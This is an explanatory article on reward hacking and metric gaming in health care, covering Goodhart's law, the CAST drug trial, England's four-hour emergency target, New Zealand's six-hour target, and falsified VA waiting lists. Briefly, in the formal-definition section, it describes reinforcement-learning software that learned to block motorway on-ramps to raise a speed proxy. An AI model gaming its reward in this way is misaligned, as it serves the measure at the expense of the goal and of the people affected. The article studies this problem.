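# Reward hacking in clinical settings: data targets met at the expense of patients

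## Measures, targets and reward hacking in medicine

Reward hacking means optimising a measurable stand-in for a goal so that the stand-in improves while the goal is served worse than before. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which software learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The pattern is older than the software, and there are many cases in health care because hospitals, insurers and drug companies all work to numerical targets. The term does not imply intent. When people or organisations knowingly exploit the rules of a measure, it is usually called gaming.

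Health systems rely on numbers because whoever pays for care cannot watch it happen. A ministry with hundreds of hospitals sees records of dates, diagnoses, bills and deaths. The outcomes it wants for patients (survival, function, comfort) often show up years later and depend heavily on how ill the patients were to begin with, whereas last week's waiting times are available today. Li and Evans (2022), in *Incentivizing performance in health care*, describe how health systems therefore try to steer providers with contracts, scorecards, rankings, rewards and penalties. Their case study is Cancer Care Ontario, a Canadian government agency that oversaw 13 regional cancer networks and 27 kidney-care networks. Every quarter the agency graded each network green, yellow or red on each indicator, ranked it against the others and held a review meeting with its leaders. It could also withdraw some of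 a network's funding.

A measure is a number calculated from records to describe care, such as the share of patients a clinic sees within 30 minutes. It becomes a target once someone attaches a reward, a penalty or an approval to it. The true objective is what the measure is meant to represent, and a proxy is anything measurable used in its place. A measure can be a decent proxy for years while nobody's income depends on it, but problems tend to start when it becomes a target.

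### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of that problem comes from monetary policy. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, first published in 1975), Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, reviewed the difficulties British authorities had with a system of monetary control they adopted in 1971. He concluded that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Banks could devise new kinds of financial asset that fell outside the controlled quantity.

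The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, is not Goodhart's wording. McIntyre (2000) credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997) and followed an earlier discussion by Keith Hoskin. Goodhart's original is more exact because it refers to the collapse of a regularity, in this case the relation between short waits and good care. A waiting time can remain an accurate record of waiting after it becomes a target, even though that relation collapses.

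In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) suppose that a statistician fits a prediction formula to honest past data and publishes it, and that the people it scores can alter their own entries with some effort. They make the largest changes to the entries that carry the most weight, which makes the predictions too favourable. A statistician who foresees this can correct the formula so that nobody gains from the manipulation. People still manipulate their entries because anyone who stopped would look worse than they are, so their effort is wasted.

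Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how governments evaluate their programmes, wrote in the 1970s that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to falsify it becomes. Its use also becomes more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track. One of Campbell's examples was a schools experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors were paid to raise pupils' test scores and taught them the answers to items on the final test. Campbell conceded that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

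Both laws came from observing how people respond to incentives, but the problem does not depend on people responding to them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) groups several distinct mechanisms under Goodhart's law. In each, somebody uses a metric to improve a system and keeps optimising after it has stopped helping.

### A definition that permits calculation

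Neither law specifies how bad things must get before the word "hacking" applies, or what qualifies a number as a proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) offer a definition that covers both in *Correlated Proxies*. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where an agent in a state s takes an action a, and a policy π is the rule that maps states to actions. In a clinic, the state might be who is in the waiting room and how long they have waited, and the action might be whom to call next and how long to see them. R(s, a) is the true reward of each step, and P(s, a) is the proxy reward. J(π, R) is the average true reward a policy earns over the states it leads to, with later steps counting for less.

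A definition has to keep out some silly cases. Suppose somebody optimises the exact opposite of the true reward. The true reward falls, but the number was never a plausible stand-in, so nobody has hacked a proxy. A policy that scores brilliantly on the proxy and only fairly well on the truth should not count either. Laidlaw and colleagues handle both cases by comparison with a base policy, which is roughly the way things were done before anyone optimised:

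- P is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with R is greater than zero over the states and actions that arise under the base policy.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for such a proxy, earns less true reward than the base policy: J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average vehicle speed and the true reward was short commutes. When people drive normally, higher average speeds mean shorter commutes. But software that optimised speed learned to have self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. A similar problem occurred in a simulation of insulin dosing.

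Suppose 100 patients a day come to a clinic, and an insurer starts to pay it according to the share who see a doctor within 30 minutes of arriving, but its goal is for patients to leave with the right treatment. Initially, the clinic sees 60 patients on time and treats 48 of them correctly. Of the 40 who wait longer, it treats only 20 correctly, because some give up and go home and others see a doctor who is rushing by then. The clinic first responds to the payment by spreading out its bookings, which helps everyone. Later, when no easy fixes remain, it cuts every appointment to five minutes.

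| Stage | Seen on time | Right treatment, on-time patients | Right treatment, late patients | Right treatment, all | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | 60 | 48 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 68 | 0.32 |
| Better booking | 80 | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 | 0.27 |
| Five-minute appointments | 95 | 57 of 95 | 3 of 5 | 60 | 0 |

The clinic's income rises at both steps, so both look like progress in the payment records alone. The last stage is reward hacking because it leaves 60 patients correctly treated, fewer than the original 68. If the short appointments had left 70 correctly treated, the last stage would not have counted as reward hacking, even though the clinic had already reached 74. The classification therefore depends heavily on the choice of base policy.

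The insurer's old records could not have warned it. They contained no five-minute appointments, and so no information about what happens in them. Laidlaw and colleagues find the same in their simulations: optimisation leads into situations that were rare under the base policy, where nothing ever secured the correlation. They also prove a limit on the damage. With σ_R and σ_P for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy,

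(gain in R) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in P) / σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

where χ² measures how far the new mix of situations has moved from the old one. Sort the clinic's visits by punctuality and by treatment, and better booking gives a χ² of 0.17. The formula then guarantees at least 3 more correctly treated patients in every 100 (the actual gain was 6). At five-minute appointments χ² reaches 0.89, and the formula allows for a loss of about 27. Pursuing a proxy is thus safer close to existing practice, and safer still if the proxy was a strong one. But the insurer would need to know r to use any of this, and for that it has to check what happened to patients in at least a sample of visits.

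### CAST: a proxy that failed without cheating

The clinic's manager knew what the insurer was paying for, but nobody in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was gaming a measure.

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. By the 1980s, several studies had found that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, regardless of how well their hearts pumped (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). Some drugs removed the extra beats, but no one had tested whether this saved lives. Two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, were approved in the United States for some rhythm disorders, and their manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

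The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for that test. It was a double-blind trial in which 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, according to the copy of its registry entry that Veeva hosts. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), patients had to have had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and at least six extra beats an hour on a portable monitor, with few or no symptoms. If the heart attack was more than 90 days old, the heart also had to be pumping weakly.

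Before randomising anyone, the investigators openly gave patients a drug and monitored their heartbeats. Only those whose extra beats fell by 80 to 90 per cent went forward, according to 2 Minute Medicine. *Preliminary report* (1989) puts the number at 1,727 of the 2,309 recruited. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already achieved the proxy on a drug.

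After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 for the drugs. The investigators stopped that part of the trial in April 1989. The final count, which Journal Watch summarised in 1991, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. These deaths had the following causes.

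| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial with somewhat different entry rules. That continuation also ended early because of excess deaths, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes.

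CAST fits the formal definition closely. Among untreated patients, the proxy tracked the true outcome, since fewer extra beats went with fewer deaths. The drugs reduced extra beats to a level that such patients would rarely have reached on their own, but survival fell below that of the placebo group, which corresponds to the base policy. The reason the drugs killed people was still unknown when the investigators published their final figures. Maloney thought that a drug of this kind might turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make the heart more vulnerable during a new shortage of blood. The extra beats may also have been more a sign of a damaged heart than a cause of death. Results with beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, suggest this, because those drugs improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats.

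Non-fatal events such as fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were equally common in both groups. A careful doctor following treated patients would have seen normal readings on the heart monitor and no unusual complications, and could not have told which deaths the drug had caused. The trial revealed the harm only because it had a placebo group and counted deaths. Hospital targets are seldom introduced with a comparison group or a count of deaths, which is one reason the evidence about them is harder to interpret.

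### How a number improves without better care

Targets differ from drugs in that the people being measured usually know the rules. Li and Evans looked for the unintended consequences in 41 papers and in interviews with 147 administrators and clinical leaders in and around Cancer Care Ontario. They found 48, of which 39 were bad. Many concern workload, morale or politics. Those that change a number without improving care mostly arise in five ways.

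Any target with a cut-off makes some patients count more than others towards meeting it. The invented clinic earns more by hurrying to see someone who has waited 28 minutes, but once a patient has waited 31 minutes, it earns the same whether the doctor arrives at 35 minutes or after two hours. This threshold effect can also occur with England's four-hour target for emergency departments. It also affects whole organisations. Officials at the Ontario agency told Li and Evans that networks which never expected to reach the provincial benchmark felt little motivation to work towards it.

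Reclassification changes the category a case is recorded under without changing the care. One kidney-care administrator in Ontario described cases that ended up in "incorrect buckets" so that they would seem to be on time. This can be hard to distinguish from honest practice. *Games People Play* (Lines, 2020) comments on a study by Tenbensel and colleagues of four New Zealand hospitals that had to get 95 per cent of emergency patients through the department within six hours. The hospitals made more use of short-stay and observation units. A patient who moves to such a unit may be getting the right care or may be waiting just as long in a different category, and a table of waiting times will look the same either way.

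Providers can also improve their figures by changing which patients they treat. Li and Evans found papers reporting that providers avoid high-risk or socially difficult patients, or select those who will improve their figures. Campbell had noticed the same kind of selection in employment offices, which concentrated on the easiest cases when they were judged by the number of people they placed. The evidence from Ontario is weaker. A few interviewees worried that networks could meet their targets by serving the majority well and leaving out homeless, poor and minority patients, but they were describing a possible problem, and no one produced a count.

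Diverted effort is harder to blame on anyone, because the measured care may really improve. The loss is in care that isn't measured. One participant in the Ontario interviews had heard that patients with digestive or rheumatic disease were being removed from surgery lists because no waiting-time indicator applied to them. Another network admitted to neglecting indicators it could not improve, to avoid coming last in the rankings. Targets can also divert money. Lines repeats the story that some British emergency departments hired "hello nurses" only to greet patients within the prescribed time, which added cost without clinical benefit. Strictly, this is waste, and it is reward hacking only if patients ended up worse off because the money was not spent on their care.

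Lastly, staff can record false information. An Ontario official recalled a provider where more than half of patients were suddenly being seen on the day of referral, and suspected that it had begun choosing whatever referral date was convenient. Li and Evans call this misrepresentation and reserve the word "gaming" for changes in behaviour. False records can leave statistical traces. Tenbensel and colleagues examined all emergency visits recorded as lasting 360 to 369 minutes. By chance, about one in ten would be logged at exactly 360, the last minute that met the six-hour target. After the target was introduced, the share ranged from 11 per cent, which is close to chance, to 38 per cent. The test detects altered times only near the limit, and it does not measure how patients fared.

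Those same hospitals had started with 56 to 81 per cent of patients inside six hours and later reported 85 to 98 per cent. Some of that improvement was real. One researcher whom Lines quotes found that the target had relieved overcrowding and made the departments better places to work. Ontario's record is better still. Of the cancer indicators that the agency had prioritised over 15 years, 89 per cent showed sustained improvement, and the people Li and Evans interviewed rarely described actual harm to patients. However, all of the interviewees were managers or clinical leaders, and one of the two researchers worked with the agency at the time. Li and Evans also did not grade the quality of the 41 papers, and their typology does not show how often the problems it describes occur.

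Nine of the 48 consequences are good. Four concern organisations: higher morale, staff seeking further training, new working relationships, and better capacity planning. The other five concern patients, who may learn more about their condition, take a more active part in treatment, be more satisfied with it, and communicate better with the people treating them. They may also benefit when improvements spread to care that nobody measures, the reverse of diverted effort. The Ontario interviews produced examples of all four organisational benefits and none of the patient benefits, but the interviewers had asked only about negative effects.

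## England's four-hour target for emergency departments

For more than twenty years, governments have judged National Health Service (NHS) emergency care in England largely by the percentage of patients who leave an emergency department within four hours of arriving. Patients count as having left when the hospital admits them to a ward, transfers them to another service or sends them home. The measure does not cover how soon a doctor saw them, what treatment they had or whether they recovered.

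### The rule and what depended on it

The government announced the four-hour target in 2000. According to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*, the threshold was 90 per cent of patients at first and had risen to 98 per cent by 2005. A new government lowered it to 95 per cent in 2010 and made it one of several indicators the following year. The official standard is still 95 per cent, but England last met it in 2013-14, according to *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. Since 2023 NHS England, which oversees the health service, has set lower interim targets: 76 per cent for March 2024, 78 per cent for March 2025 and March 2026, and an average of 85 per cent by 2028-29.

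In the early years, managers' jobs could depend on the four-hour figure. From 2001 the government published a star rating for each NHS organisation, which combined about 50 targets into one score. The ratings covered areas including emergency departments, ambulance services and waiting lists for planned treatment. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror" because managers with poor scores were publicly shamed and more likely to be sacked.

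Hospitals that reached the target early, in 2004 and 2005, received extra funds for investment. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) explains that by 2011-12, a hospital that missed the 95 per cent target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for every patient who had stayed more than four hours. That was about twice the average payment of $140 for treating an emergency patient. Departments installed computer systems that tracked each patient's time and alerted doctors as the limit approached. One medical student complained that staff no longer knew patients by their names or conditions, only by how long they had been there.

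### How hospitals and ambulance services responded

The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. Patients were also more satisfied. Bevan and Hood asked how much of this improvement was real and collected evidence of five responses that could improve the figures on their own.

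Patient departures peaked at the four-hour mark. British Medical Association surveys found that hospitals commonly brought in extra staff for the period when the government measured performance, and cancelled operations scheduled for that period. The clock started only when a patient came in, so some hospitals left patients queuing outside in ambulances until they were confident of dealing with them within four hours. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency patients within 12 hours of admission, and inspectors found that staff had put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

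Some of these practices are worse than others. Extra staff improved care for anyone who came that week, and the only deception was treating the week as typical. Ambulance queues are more dangerous, because an ambulance waiting outside a hospital cannot answer the next call. Bevan and Hood cite a newspaper report of a teenage boy's death after a two-hour ambulance delay, but one case does not show how often this happened. The peak at four hours could have arisen because staff hurried patients who were close to the limit, admitted people who did not need a bed, or entered false times.

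Patients reported longer waits than the official figures showed. Officially, 139 of England's 158 acute hospital trusts (the organisations that run NHS hospitals) dealt with 90 per cent of emergency patients within four hours in 2002-03. In a survey, only 69 per cent of patients said they had been dealt with in that time. Two years later the official figure was 96 per cent and the survey figure 77 per cent. People may well overestimate how long they have waited, which would explain part of the gap. The survey figure also rose by eight points, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

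The evidence on ambulances is more damning. From 1996, ambulance services were meant to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but in 1999-2000 some managed only 40 per cent. The target became a key part of their star ratings in 2002-03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent. If times were recorded accurately, the number of arrivals should fall gradually with each successive minute. In some services, it jumped at eight minutes and dropped sharply just afterwards. Government inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" times to under eight minutes. That is hard to explain innocently, whereas a hospital can really speed up the care of someone who has been waiting for three and a half hours.

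Ambulance services also had some freedom to decide which calls counted. The share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, and the rules were unclear about when the clock started. Because of quirks in the classification, some patients in urgent need waited behind less ill patients who had been put in the top category.

Nobody audited these figures systematically, even though the organisations being judged supplied most of them. Evidence of gaming surfaced by chance, in inspections and inquiries. Bevan and Hood quote studies, some of them about waiting lists, in which between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had engaged in gaming. They concluded that no one could tell how far the improvements were genuine. They also feared that honest managers would see that honesty put them at a disadvantage and start to game as well. They proposed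 independent audits of the data, unannounced visits, and some uncertainty about exactly what the government would measure and when.

### Evidence that the target saved lives

Bevan and Hood documented gaming but could not determine whether the target had left emergency patients better or worse off overall. The overall effect is difficult to establish because the target applied to all of England at once, leaving no comparison group, and because nobody had systematically collected data on waits beforehand. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) overcame both problems by using the spike at four hours.

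In 2011-12 and 2012-13, more than 10 per cent of patients in major departments left in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit. Without a target, there would be no reason for departures to cluster there. The three economists therefore estimated the smooth distribution of waits that would otherwise have occurred and compared it with the actual one. The technique, called bunching, comes from research on how taxpayers respond to tax thresholds.

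An estimate of the target's effect on deaths must account for the mix of patients who leave just before four hours. Some would have left then anyway, and others would have stayed longer without the target. If the second group is sicker, the death rate among patients leaving just before the limit will rise even if the target has no effect on anyone's health. Suppose that 1,000 patients would have left at that point anyway, of whom 20 would die within a month, and that the target brings forward another 1,000, of whom 40 would have died within a month without it. If only 52 of the 2,000 die, rather than the expected 60, the target has prevented eight deaths, or 13 per cent of those expected.

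The calculation only works if staff do not selectively hurry the healthier of the late patients. If they did, the expected number of deaths would be too high, and the target would seem to save people who were never in danger. Gruber and colleagues compared the recorded characteristics of patients whose departure time had moved with those of the rest and found little meaningful difference. Unrecorded differences could still bias the result.

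The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute that two of the economists worked with, published a plain-language account of the findings. The table combines the study's estimates with those in the IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020).

| Outcome among patients affected by the target | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Time in the department | 21 minutes shorter (8 per cent) |
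| Time in the department, patients moved from after four hours to before | 59 minutes shorter |
| Admissions to a ward | Up by about 12 per cent |
| Cost per patient | Up by £95, from about £1,900 |
| Deaths within 30 days | Down by 14 per cent |
| Deaths within a year | Down from 9 to 8.7 per cent of patients |

The one-year figure looks small next to the 30-day figure mainly because many more patients die within a year than within 30 days. The number of deaths avoided fell only slightly over that time, so most of the patients saved in the first month were still alive a year later. The IFS estimates that the target led to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012-13. The cost per additional year of life in good health was similar to the £20,000 to £30,000 that the NHS usually accepts for a treatment.

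The same results also show gaming. Many of the extra patients admitted had minor problems and received little treatment on the ward, and hospitals had plausibly admitted them only to meet the four-hour target. The government still paid for their stays. Doctors also ordered more tests in the emergency department.

Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients to test whether the extra admissions or the shorter waits had reduced deaths. The target's effect on waiting times varied with the severity of patients' conditions but was similar whether the wards were full or had space. Its effect on the chance of admission varied with crowding on the wards but was similar across levels of severity. The reduction in deaths varied with severity and not with crowding, so it followed waiting times rather than admissions. It was largest for sepsis, strokes and diseases of the blood vessels, where early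 treatment matters, and there was no effect for several cancers, where a few hours make little difference.

A target can therefore be gamed and still save lives. The same pressure can lead a hospital to put a patient with a sprained wrist on a ward for an hour, which wastes money, and to get a patient with sepsis to specialist treatment an hour earlier, even if the manager is thinking only of the fine. Under the definition that Laidlaw and colleagues use, which compares results with previous practice, the target as a whole was not reward hacking in those years, since the true objective improved. Individual practices could still qualify. A study of emergency department records would miss the harm to a person waiting at home for an ambulance that is stuck outside a hospital, because that person does not appear in the records.

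The IFS also suggests that such a crude rule might work because it covers everyone, including seriously ill patients whose condition staff have not yet recognised. A target limited to sepsis or stroke would leave those patients out and would give hospitals a reason to adjust the diagnoses they record.

### New Zealand's six-hour target

New Zealand's target of 95 per cent within six hours began in 2009 and carried far weaker penalties than England's. The health ministry published results every three months, and the minister put informal pressure on chief executives who did badly. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) draws on records from four hospitals for 2007 to 2012 and 68 interviews in which staff discussed the target. It defines gaming as anything that made performance look better than it was, whether or not patients were harmed.

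Besides the surplus of stays logged at exactly 360 minutes, they looked for a spike in departures just before the six-hour limit and an unusual number of stays of 15 minutes or less. They measured the spike by taking the percentage of admitted patients who left in the last 15 minutes before the limit and subtracting the average for the 15-minute periods on either side. If 9 per cent left in those last 15 minutes, 4 per cent in the period before and 2 per cent in the period after, the spike is 9 − (4 + 2)/2 = 6 percentage points.

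| Hospital | Within six hours, April to June 2009 | Within six hours, October to December 2012 | Spike in 2012 | Spending on the target per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | Over 8 points | NZ$6 |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | About 4 points | NZ$15 |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | About 4 points | NZ$17 |
| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | About 4 points | NZ$32 |

In 2009 only Hospital 2, which had set its own six-hour target a year earlier, had a visible spike. By 2012 Hospitals 1 and 4 gamed the most, though they had almost nothing else in common. Hospital 1 was small and spent little, and its chief executive put intense pressure on emergency staff. The staff had few places to send patients, so they used corridors and a handful of observation beds, or recorded patients as having left when they were still there. A surgical patient who arrived at 10 p.m. might move to the assessment unit just before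 4 a.m. because no surgical registrar worked overnight.

Hospital 4 spent five times as much per visit, and its senior managers fully backed the target from 2011. It gamed the target through a short-stay unit that opened that year. In 2012, 24 per cent of its emergency patients had recorded stays of less than 15 minutes, because the hospital included people referred by family doctors and sent directly to the unit. Each counted as meeting the target without taking up space in the emergency department. If these patients still made up 24 per cent of the total at the end of 2012, excluding them would have lowered the hospital's score only from 97.8 per cent to about 97.1. Moving other patients to the short-stay unit shortly before the four-hour limit may have helped the score more.

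Staff at all four hospitals described stopping the clock while the patient was still in the department, although the interviewer had not asked about gaming. A staff member at Hospital 2 called the practice "quite unsafe". Someone at Hospital 3 refused to do it, saying that staff need to know who is in the department. Hospital 3, where managers applied less pressure and clinicians resisted more, was the only one of the four to miss the target.

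The hospitals gamed the target more as they approached 95 per cent, although Tenbensel and colleagues had expected the worst performers to game it most. The real improvements for patients came in the first 18 months, before gaming intensified. After that, hospitals could gain the last few points more easily by using new short-stay units than by changing how the wards worked. No one outside the hospitals checked the times. The study covered only four hospitals, mostly large and urban, so it cannot show how common any of this was across the country. However, the order of events fits what happened in England, where the early gains also seem to have been partly real.

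In *Beyond Targets*, a reply from New Zealand's Health Quality and Safety Commission, Hamblin and Shuker (2020) describe the gaming as "gilding the lily" of a genuine improvement. They found it notable that publicity and informal pressure were enough to provoke it, because earlier studies had mostly found gaming where large sums of money or people's jobs were at stake. They doubt that audits alone would solve the problem, since checking data also costs money, and would prefer measures that hospitals agree on with the government and local people. Tenbensel and colleagues suggest the cheaper precaution of monitoring the spikes and revising a target once it shows signs of losing its effect after two or three years.

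### Bonuses for a good March

For 2024-25 NHS England set aside £150 million of capital funding to reward trusts and local health boards that did well on waiting times. Some awards depended on performance over the whole year. Others depended on March 2025 alone, and went to the ten trusts with the best four-hour figures that month, provided they exceeded 78 per cent, and to the ten that had improved most since the previous March.

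*Capital Incentive Schemes* (Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle, 2025) analysed the results for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), the professional body for emergency doctors. One trust's four-hour performance rose from 67.1 per cent in February to 88.4 per cent in March, then fell more steeply than the others' in the following months. Three trusts that had surged into the top ten in March dropped out in April, with falls of 2.3 to 7.1 percentage points.

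But emergency departments usually do better as winter ends, so an improvement in March is weak evidence that the bonus worked. National performance rose by 1.6 percentage points between February and March 2025. It had risen by 3.3 points over the same period in 2024, and by 1.9 points between December 2024 and January 2025, in midwinter, with no apparent link to a bonus. Some trusts in line for an award got worse as March approached. Boothman and colleagues conclude that there is no sound basis for crediting the bonus with the national improvement.

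A rise of 21.3 points in one month is 13 times the national change, and it coincided with a deadline that everyone knew about. Boothman and colleagues see signs of a deliberate effort to qualify for the money, and they describe this part of the scheme as an encouragement to gaming. That does not mean the figures were falsified. A clinician in one of the departments that improved markedly described managers pressing wards to send patients home, an extra porter, a support worker reassigned to take blood samples, and an operations manager who stayed until ten at night. Patients moved to the adult wards within four hours for the first time in months. Those who came that March probably got better care, which raises the question of why the hospital did not work that way all year. Without evidence that patients were worse off than before, this looks like real effort timed for the measurement, much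 like the extra staff of 2003.

The rules also raised some trusts' figures without the trusts doing anything. NHS England combined each major department's results with those of nearby minor injury units, which almost always meet the target. Of the 33 trusts that won awards for four-hour performance, 11 had higher figures for this reason, and one went from 65.8 to 83.3 per cent. In the ranking for the whole year, one winner came eighth but would have come 93rd on its major department's results alone. NHS England chose this method, so the trusts did not gain this advantage by gaming, but the method gave money meant for major emergency departments to some that had not improved.

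NHS England ran another scheme in March 2026, worth £80 million. To qualify, a trust's major department had to deal with 90 per cent of patients within four hours and keep waits of 12 hours or more below 5 per cent. The most improved trusts could also get a share if they reduced their 12-hour waits. The scheme included a condition on 12-hour waits, which Boothman and colleagues had asked for, but it again rewarded a single month's performance instead of the quarter or longer they had wanted. According to RCEM's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026), 77.1 per cent of patients left within four hours that March. This was the best result since the summer of 2021, but below the 78 per cent target.

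### Twelve-hour waits

The National Audit Office reports that 74.9 per cent of patients were within the four-hour limit over the whole of 2025-26, up from a low of 70.8 per cent in 2022-23. Eye clinics, minor injury units and similar services met the limit for about 96 per cent of patients or more, while major departments met it for 60.9 per cent. Since about 61 per cent of all visits are to major departments, England can reach its 78 per cent target even if a third of the patients in those departments wait longer than four hours.

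A hospital that must reach 95 per cent has to move nearly everyone within four hours, including patients who need a bed. At 78 per cent, it can concentrate on people with minor problems and leave the sickest waiting. Boothman and colleagues worry about this threshold effect. The evidence on mortality is also a limited guide to the present, because Gruber and colleagues studied years in which most hospitals were meeting the 95 per cent standard. According to the IFS account, the target works well for patients "at least when hospitals are broadly meeting the standard".

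The share of patients who spent 12 hours or more in the department rose from about 3 per cent before the pandemic to about 10 per cent in 2025-26. The National Audit Office estimates that in 2025 there were 1.2 million waits of 12 to 24 hours and more than 500,000 of over 24 hours. The data on the longest waits are unvalidated, and NHS England has doubts about their quality.

The Office for National Statistics found that people who wait 12 hours or more are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who wait two hours. Patients who wait for a bed tend to be more seriously ill to begin with, so such comparisons can overstate the effect of the wait itself. *Scoping review of the effectiveness of 10 high-impact initiatives* cites research that also links longer waits to deaths, with one extra death for every 82 admitted patients who moved to a ward later than six to eight hours after arrival.

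The number of 12-hour waits also depends on when the clock starts. In March 2026, more than 135,000 people spent 12 hours or more in major emergency departments, counting from arrival. RCEM puts the number at 46,665 when the count starts from a doctor's decision to admit. In 2025, NHS England set its first numerical limit on these waits, allowing up to 10 per cent of patients to wait 12 hours or more from arrival. It met that limit in 2025-26, even though the share of patients waiting that long was about three times what it was before the pandemic.

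## Waiting lists in Phoenix and in England

Emergency departments record nearly everyone who walks in, but a waiting list for planned care contains only the patients whom staff have added and not yet removed. It can therefore look short because patients are missing from it. At a veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, staff entered false dates and left patients off the official list. In England, NHS trusts remove cases lawfully, and the government has openly paid for more removals. Nobody has shown that the English practice harmed patients, but the published data are not enough to detect such harm.

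### False dates in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. In 2011 it set a goal of seeing patients within 14 days of their "desired date", the day the patient or doctor wanted the appointment. Senior managers listed waiting times among their achievements in the annual appraisals that influenced their bonuses and pay rises. The director in Phoenix received a bonus of about $8,500 for 2013, which the VA later took back.

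Clerks could record a short wait without finding an earlier appointment. Suppose a veteran phoned on 1 March, wanted to come as soon as possible, and learned that the first free appointment was on 9 June. The true wait was 100 days. But once the veteran accepted that date, the clerk could leave the booking screen, start again and enter 9 June as the desired date, which made the recorded wait zero.

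When a clinic could not book a new patient, staff were supposed to add the patient to an electronic waiting list, and the recorded wait began only once they did. In Phoenix, many new patients remained on enrolment lists or paper printouts instead, so their waits were not recorded.

In April 2014 Samuel Foote, a doctor who had retired from the hospital, alleged publicly that as many as 40 veterans had died while waiting. The VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published an interim report in May and a final one in August. For a sample of 226 new patients, the hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, with 43 per cent waiting longer than the 14-day limit. The inspector general found that the average was 115 days and that about 84 per cent had waited longer than the limit. About 1,400 veterans were properly on the electronic list, but another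 1,700 were waiting and not on it. Investigators later found over 3,500 more, many of them on unofficial lists.

The findings on deaths were narrower than many headlines suggested. The inspector general's doctors reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and identified 28 with clinically significant delays linked to access or scheduling, six of whom had died. They found poor care unrelated to scheduling in another 17 patients, of whom 14 had died. Forty patients had died while on the electronic list, though not necessarily because of the wait. In its final report, the inspector general's office wrote that it was "unable to conclusively assert" that a lack of timely, good care had caused the deaths. But at a congressional hearing in September, the inspector general's chief doctor accepted that delays had contributed to deaths, while maintaining that the review could not establish cause.

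It is also unclear whether the 14-day target made real waits longer. Earlier waiting times relied on the same desired date, so nobody had a reliable baseline. But the false dates did hide a shortage of appointments from the people who could have paid for more.

Other VA facilities had similar problems. In a national audit that summer, 13 per cent of the scheduling staff interviewed said someone had told them to enter a desired date other than the one the veteran had asked for. The secretary of veterans affairs resigned, and the VA removed the 14-day goal from managers' performance plans. Congress then gave veterans who faced a wait of more than 30 days, or lived far from a VA clinic, access to private care at public expense. Since 2019 the limits have been 20 days for primary and mental health care and 28 days for specialist care. The recorded starting date of a wait still matters because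 it can affect whether a veteran qualifies for private care.

The problems continued after the old target ended. In 2016 the inspector general's office reported that staff in Phoenix had wrongly cancelled about a quarter of the specialist referrals it sampled, and that delayed care might have contributed to one patient's death. In 2022 the office criticised the VA for calculating waiting times from inconsistent starting dates without making this clear to the public. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still had VA health care on its list of high-risk programmes in 2025.

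### How England calculates its waiting list

In England, a waiting-time clock starts when someone refers a patient for planned, consultant-led care. It stops when treatment begins, when a clinician decides to monitor the patient or not to treat them, when the patient declines treatment, or when the patient dies. The standard is that 92 per cent of the cases on the list should have waited no more than 18 weeks. The NHS has not met it since 2016, and the government has promised to meet it again by March 2029. The interim target for March 2026 was 65 per cent.

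The list counts referrals, which the NHS calls pathways, and one person can have several. At the end of March 2026 it held 7.1 million pathways belonging to about 6 million people, according to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data March 2026* (2026).

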